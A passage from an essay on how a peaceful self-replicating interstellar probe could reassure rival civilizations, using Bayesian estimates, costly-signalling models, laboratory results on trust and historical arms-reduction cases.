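A rival could avoid being fired on by keeping its probes out of settled systems, but it might not know which systems were settled. A probe travelling ten light-years at a tenth of light speed arrives with information 110 years old, unless its makers have sent it an update. By then, a system that looked empty when they chose it may have a seed in it. The rule would therefore have to include a warning and enough time for the newcomer to stop building. Even so, two pledged seeds could fight over a system that each believed it had settled first.

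The broadest rule would let the seed hunt berserkers anywhere. In principle this offers the most protection, but ships from another star would arrive too late to stop a fast-growing berserker, and a slow-growing one would leave time for inspection before anyone had to fire. To stop the fast ones, the line would need guards in every system in advance, including systems it had no other reason to enter, and its neighbours could easily mistake this for conquest. The seed would also look like a berserker to any rival it hunted by mistake.

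To compare the rules, imagine a rival with 1,000 harmless factories, 20 of them in systems the seed's line has settled. As before, 5 percent of harmless machines fail the test, and whenever its rule allows, the seed fires on those that fail.

| Rule | Risk from berserkers | Factories the rival can expect to lose | Fear it causes in the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire only after an attack | High if they grow fast, lower if they grow slowly | None | Low, if the rival believes the seed will follow the rule |
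| Fire on unidentified replicators in settled systems | Low at first in guarded systems, but berserkers can grow elsewhere | 1 | Moderate, because the rival can stay out if it knows the boundaries |
| Hunt berserkers anywhere | Lowest for slow growers; fast ones still escape unless guards are already there | Up to 50 | High, because none of its factories within reach is safe |

The last two rules become more alike as the seed's line settles more systems. A rival may accept the rule for settled systems when it covers ten of them, but thousands of years later the rule may cover most of the stars nearby. The makers could permanently exempt some systems, but a berserker could then grow in them undisturbed.

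## What a rival learns from seeing an armed seed

A distant rival can see a seed's lasers but not the rule its makers chose for firing them, so it has to work out what kind of seed would build lasers.

Let *p* be the rival's estimate, before it sees any weapons, of the chance that the seed is peaceful and will keep its pledge. Let *a* be the chance that a peaceful seed would arm, and suppose that aggressors always arm. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, seeing arms changes the rival's estimate to

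*pa* / (*pa* + 1 − *p*).

Suppose a rival starts with a 0.5 probability that a seed is peaceful and assumes that every hostile seed is armed. Seeing weapons lowers that probability only to 0.49 if the rival thinks 95 percent of peaceful seeds are armed, but to 0.09 if it thinks 10 percent are.

| Belief before seeing arms | 95% of peaceful seeds arm | 50% arm | 10% arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
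| 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.29 |

Arms therefore discredit the pledge only if the rival thinks peaceful seeds have little reason to carry them. A rival that has fought berserkers will expect peaceful seeds to be armed, but one that has never seen a berserker may conclude that the weapons are meant for it. A rival that armed itself against berserkers while wishing nobody harm also knows from its own example that a peaceful civilization can carry weapons.

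An aggressor can travel unarmed and build its weapons later, so a rival cannot be sure that an unarmed seed is peaceful, as it could if aggressors always carried weapons. Suppose half of aggressors are visibly armed, compared with 10 percent of peaceful seeds. If the rival initially gives a seed a 0.5 chance of being peaceful, it would lower that to 0.17 on seeing weapons and raise it to 0.64 on seeing none. If aggressors were visibly armed as rarely as peaceful seeds, seeing whether a seed was armed would not change the rival's estimate.

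### Why belief is only half of fear

A rival may believe the pledge as much as before and still feel less safe, because the weapons raise what it would lose if it were wrong. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, describe a game that includes both effects. Two parties each choose a dovish or a hawkish action. A normal party gets 1 if both are dovish and 0 if both are hawkish. It gets *g*, which is less than 1, if it alone is hawkish, and loses *l* if it alone is dovish. A bad party is always hawkish. Even if a normal party expects every other normal party to be dovish, it will be dovish itself only when its chance of facing a bad one is no more than

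(1 − *g*) / (1 − *g* + *l*).

Above that limit, two normal parties end up in conflict although both would prefer peace.

With *g* at 0.5 and *l* at 1, peace is possible only if the rival's doubt that the seed is peaceful is no more than about 33 percent. A rival that starts out 80 percent sure the seed is peaceful, and thinks 95 percent of peaceful seeds arm, has a doubt of 21 percent after seeing the lasers, so peace is still possible. If it thinks only 10 percent of peaceful seeds arm, its doubt rises to 71 percent and it turns hawkish.

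Now suppose the seed's weapons could do the rival so much damage that *l* rises from 1 to 5. The weapons raise the rival's doubt only from 0.20 to 0.21, but the limit falls to 0.09, so even the original doubt would be too much. If the rival could see that the weapons were unable to reach it, *l* would stay roughly where it was. That would not help a seed whose weapons had already cut the rival's belief to 0.29.

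### Why a strong defense makes reassurance harder

The seed could give something up to try to make the rival more confident that the seed is peaceful. Montgomery argues that a state that wants only security usually has to make itself more vulnerable to show that this is all it wants. Montgomery thinks reassurance is no easier in the safest of Jervis's four worlds, where defense has the advantage and observers can tell defensive arms from offensive ones. Many scholars had thought it was easiest there.

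When defense works well, every state has reason to build it, including one that hopes to attack later, so observers can know exactly what kind of arms a state has without knowing its motives. A state must also make large concessions before they reveal anything about its motives. Suppose, with invented figures, that one unit of defense stops five units of attack, and that the seed and its rival each have 100 units of both. Either would need more than 500 units of attack to succeed. If the seed scraps all its offensive arms, it gives up only an attack that would have failed, and a patient aggressor might do the same. To make itself vulnerable to the rival, the seed would also have to dismantle more than four-fifths of its defenses.

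When attack has the advantage, a state that relies on purely defensive arms shows its motives clearly but may not survive. Montgomery's safe case therefore requires that neither attack nor defense has the advantage, and that offensive and defensive arms can be told apart. Under these conditions, an aggressor has something to lose by giving up offensive arms, and a peaceful state can still protect itself without them.

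If space strongly favors the defender, a rival would learn little from a seed's defensive lasers, because an aggressor would probably start by building them too. But the rival would have less need to know the seed's intentions. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. In the model, states do best when defense has a large advantage, because attacking is difficult and a small arsenal is enough to deter it. As the advantage shifts toward attack, their welfare falls and later rises again. The balance that makes it easiest to reassure a rival may therefore not be the one that leaves states best off.

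Millidge argues that the defender has only a small advantage between neighbouring stars, so conditions there may be closer to the neutral balance Montgomery requires. The seed would still need arms that a rival could recognise as defensive from light-years away, and short-range lasers come closest to meeting that requirement.

### Battleships, troop cuts and tanks

Montgomery illustrates his argument with the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War, Nikita Khrushchev's troop cuts, and Mikhail Gorbachev's arms reductions.

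Britain needed battleships to protect the sea routes that brought in much of its food, but the same ships could blockade Germany. When Germany began building a large battle fleet in 1898, Britain saw a threat to its survival. Neither country could give up the ships that frightened the other without weakening its own defense. Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite a later account by Edward Grey, Britain's foreign secretary, who thought each side had taken the other's arms purchases as hostile acts. A seed whose lasers can destroy both berserkers and habitats would have the same problem.

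In January 1960 Khrushchev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 1.2 million troops, about a third. He was relying more on nuclear missiles, so the country could still deter an attack with far fewer soldiers. A hostile government might have made the same cut to save money. Similarly, a seed that scrapped its lasers while its factory kept growing would give up little, because it could replace the lasers later.

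In December 1988 Gorbachev promised to cut 500,000 troops and 10,000 tanks, and to withdraw from Eastern Europe units equipped for assault landings and river crossings. The Soviet Union would have needed forces like these to attack, and supporters of non-offensive defense wanted armies to do without them.

The size of a concession does not fully explain whether an adversary reads it correctly. *Getting Your Message Across* (Bowen 2021) used archives to study how American policymakers assessed nine Soviet attempts at reassurance, and found that they judged five correctly. They misjudged Khrushchev's 1956 troop cut but correctly judged his 1960 cut, which was about the same size, and the Soviet cut of 1988. Bowen argues that policymakers believe a foreign leader who visibly risks his own position, for example by defying his army. A rival watching a seed through a telescope would have no evidence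 of such a risk, and an AI running a seed may have no internal opponents who could threaten its position.

### A gesture that a hostile seed would refuse

Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, is more optimistic. He argues that trustworthy parties can reassure each other with costly signals, which are actions that a hostile party would lose too much by copying. This works if trustworthy parties are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate. Both kinds of party lose if their restraint is exploited, but a hostile one also gives up the chance to exploit others, which it wants.

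His model has two rounds. Each player knows whether it is peaceful or hostile but not what the other is. Both choose at the same moment to cooperate or defect, see what the other did, and choose again. The first-round stakes are α times the second-round stakes. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested the model on volunteers with these second-round payoffs:

| Player's type | Both cooperate | Only the other cooperates | Both defect | Only the player cooperates |
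|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peaceful | $1.00 | $0.67 | $0.33 | $0 |
| Hostile | $0.67 | $1.00 | $0.33 | $0 |

A hostile player can defect at once or pretend to be peaceful and defect in the second round. Pretending lowers its first-round payoff by α/3, whichever type it faces. If the other player is peaceful and believes the pretence, the hostile player gains an extra 2/3 in the second round. If the chance that the other player is peaceful is *t*, pretending raises the hostile player's second-round payoff by 2*t*/3 on average, so it will defect at once only if α is at least 2*t*.

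When cooperation convinces, a peaceful player that cooperates first gains α/3 + 2/3 if the other is peaceful too, and loses α/3 if it is not. It will take the risk when

*t*(α + 2) ≥ (1 − *t*)α.

If *t* is below one-half, α must be no more than 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*). Between the two limits, peaceful players cooperate and hostile ones don't, so a player's first move reveals its type.

The range runs from 0.67 to 2 when *t* is one-third, from 0.2 to 0.25 when *t* is 0.1, and from 0.02 to about 0.0204 when *t* is 0.01. It never disappears, which is why Kydd holds that peaceful states can reassure each other however mistrustful they are at first. But a very distrustful pair would have to choose the stakes almost exactly, because hostile players would pretend to be peaceful if the stakes were slightly too low, and peaceful players would refuse the risk if they were slightly too high.

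### What people did in the laboratory

Yoder and Haynes ran 18 sessions with 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, and collected 8,046 observations. In each game the computer paired two players at random, gave each a type, and told both that the other had a one in three, one in two or two in three chance of being peaceful. The computer also varied α from 0.2 to 2. After the first round, each player guessed the other's type, earning 50 cents if correct, and rated their confidence in the guess. Then both players chose again.

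The signals worked in the direction Kydd predicted. At the lowest stakes, peaceful players made fewer than 60 percent of the cooperative first moves, so such a move was weak evidence that a player was peaceful. At the highest stakes, they made nearly 85 percent of those moves, but far fewer peaceful players risked cooperating first. Two peaceful players were most likely to cooperate in the second round at intermediate stakes.

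Peaceful players still cooperated much less than the model predicts. It predicts that every peaceful pair will cooperate in the second round under 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes. With all levels of trust combined, the share of pairs that did so peaked at just over 40 percent, at α = 0.6. With the highest initial trust, it peaked at 54 percent. With the lowest initial trust, 60 to 80 percent of peaceful pairs failed to cooperate even at intermediate stakes. Some of this is unsurprising because Kydd's range of workable stakes narrows as trust falls, but the results count against his view that initial mistrust need not prevent reassurance.

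Part of the shortfall arose because peaceful players were too pessimistic. They defected 43 percent of the time in situations where cooperating first would have earned them more on average. At high trust and α = 0.6, for example, cooperating first earned an average of $0.91 and defecting earned $0.65. When the other player cooperated, these defectors raised their estimate of the chance that it was peaceful by 19 percentage points, compared with 25 for those who had cooperated. The defectors were right about the other player's type 65 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for the cooperators.

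Students playing for a dollar are a weak guide to how governments would behave, and a weaker one to a civilization that did not evolve on Earth. Yoder and Haynes allow that policymakers may come closer to the model. The experiment does show that a signal can be informative without convincing its intended observer. The seed's makers can calculate what a rational rival should conclude, but the actual rival may judge the seed more harshly.

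### Rosato's case for permanent competition

Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, argues that great powers are always in a security dilemma, which almost invariably makes them compete. He rejects the view, associated with Jervis and others, that a favorable balance between attack and defense can free them from this dilemma. In *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (2014), he argued that neither a state's domestic character nor its behavior reliably reveals its intentions.

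According to the International Security policy brief *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, states seldom make large arms cuts because cuts can leave them vulnerable and look like weakness. Buying defensive weapons also reveals little about a state's intentions. Delegates to the World Disarmament Conference of 1932 could not agree on which weapons were defensive, and a great power has several missions that require a mix of offensive and defensive weapons. A seed meant to guard against berserkers and deter rivals would need a mix too.

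Both kinds of state also have reasons to mislead. An aggressor may act peacefully until it is ready to attack, and a peaceful state may act aggressively to deter attackers. Likewise, if a peaceful seed tried to look dangerous, a rival could learn less from its appearance. Rosato thinks future intentions are even harder to judge than present ones, and this also applies to a seed whose later copies may lack the pledge.

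Gorbachev's cuts are a possible counterexample to Rosato's argument, but he maintains in a later book that the United States and the Soviet Union still mistrusted each other and competed for advantage even at the end of the Cold War. The cuts could still have reduced that mistrust without ending it, much as the signals in the laboratory did.

Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015), replying to his 2014 article in *Correspondence*, think he is too quick to conclude that uncertainty leads to competition. Yoder and Haynes argue that a rational state cannot treat others as certainly hostile when it has evidence that they may not be. A rival that sees a 0.49 chance that the other side is peaceful has good reason for caution, but it would be wrong to act as though the chance were zero. Yoder and Haynes accept, however, that some people may act on worst-case assumptions.

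Rosato's theory also concerns great powers that can reach one another's vital interests. A seed and a rival ten light-years apart may have little to compete over until their settlements meet, although long-range lasers would make competition start sooner.

### Watching a neighbour that may never answer

A rival can do the probability calculation without communicating with the seed. It can revise its belief after seeing a seed once, even if the seed doesn't know the rival exists. Montgomery's argument also applies here, provided the rival can tell one kind of weapon from another through its telescopes.

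Kydd's model carries over less well because it needs a second round. At ten light-years, a seed that makes a concession must wait 20 years to see the response, and both sides may grow in the meantime. Suppose the stakes double every ten years and the seed gives up something worth as much as everything now at stake, so that α is 1. When the response arrives, the stakes have quadrupled and α has fallen to 0.25. That is well below the minimum of 0.67 when *t* is one-third, so a hostile seed would have reason to make the same concession and collect its reward later. To be convincing, a seed would have to give up a lot compared with what it expects to have decades later.

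The right size for the concession also depends on how much the seed trusts the rival, and a rival that has never communicated with the seed can't know that. A concession with α at 0.22 separates peaceful seeds from hostile ones if both put the rival's chance of being peaceful at 0.1. If they put it at one-third, hostile seeds would sometimes make the concession too. Experimenters told the laboratory players these odds, but two civilizations that have never communicated may not even agree that they are playing the same game.

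Acemoglu and Wolitzky identify a further danger when neither side knows what the other has seen. They distinguish misperception, which is seeing an action wrongly, from misunderstanding, which is not knowing what the other party saw. Suppose the seed dismantles a laser, but dust hides the work and the rival sees only a new mirror, which is actually for a telescope. The rival arms in response. Having just made a concession, the seed thinks the rival armed without provocation, so it rebuilds the laser. If both had known about the mistake, they could have discounted it.

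In their repeated game, public misperceptions eventually give way to cooperation, but private ones can trap both parties in permanent conflict, with substantial probability even when each misperception is extremely unlikely. This result qualifies Kydd's finding, from a game played only once, that tragic conflicts between peaceful states should be a small share of all conflicts as information improves. Observations across interstellar distances are private unless someone transmits them. A seed and a rival could reduce the risk of permanent conflict by broadcasting what they see each other doing, but the broadcasts might attract a berserker that listens for radio signals.

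### Disarming where berserkers may be near

Kydd's peaceful player risks exploitation only by the other player. A seed that disarms to convince a rival also risks attack by berserkers, which ignore the gesture. Suppose the seed loses another α/3 to this exposure in the first round, as much as a peaceful player loses when a hostile one exploits it, and that later cooperation adds no exposure. If hostile seeds face the same loss, the workable range for *t* = 1/3 shrinks from 0.67–2 to 0.33–0.5. Reassurance is still possible, but the concession must be smaller and fall within a much narrower range.

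A hostile seed might avoid the drawback of disarming by hiding some weapons to use against berserkers. It would then pretend to be peaceful whenever α was below 0.67, while an honest seed would refuse to disarm when α was above 0.5, so no concession would distinguish the two. The rival would need sensors that could find hidden weapons before it could trust visible disarmament, and those sensors could also find the seed's spare copies.

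The seed can do better by giving up equipment that matters to a rival but hardly matters to a berserker. Interstellar launchers are the best candidate, because an aggressor would lose more by giving them up than would a seed that only guards its own system. The concession is less convincing if the seed's factory can rebuild the launchers quickly.

The more common the rival thinks berserkers are, the less the seed needs to disarm. If both sides know that berserkers are common, disarming is very dangerous, but arms do little to discredit the pledge because most peaceful seeds would carry them. If both know that berserkers are rare, arms are more suspicious, but going without them is less risky. The most difficult case is when the seed has seen a berserker and the rival hasn't, because the rival has more reason to distrust weapons that the seed has good reason to keep.

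Suppose 95 percent of peaceful seeds arm if they have seen a berserker and 10 percent arm otherwise, and the rival thinks there is a 20 percent chance that this seed has seen one. It therefore expects 27 percent of peaceful seeds to arm. When it sees the weapons, its belief that the seed is peaceful falls from 0.5 to 0.21. If it knew that the seed had seen a berserker, its belief would fall only to 0.49. A radio message that only reports the berserker would not be enough, because an aggressor could send the same message. The seed could instead give the coordinates of the moon that the berserker is taking apart, so that the rival can check with its own telescopes.
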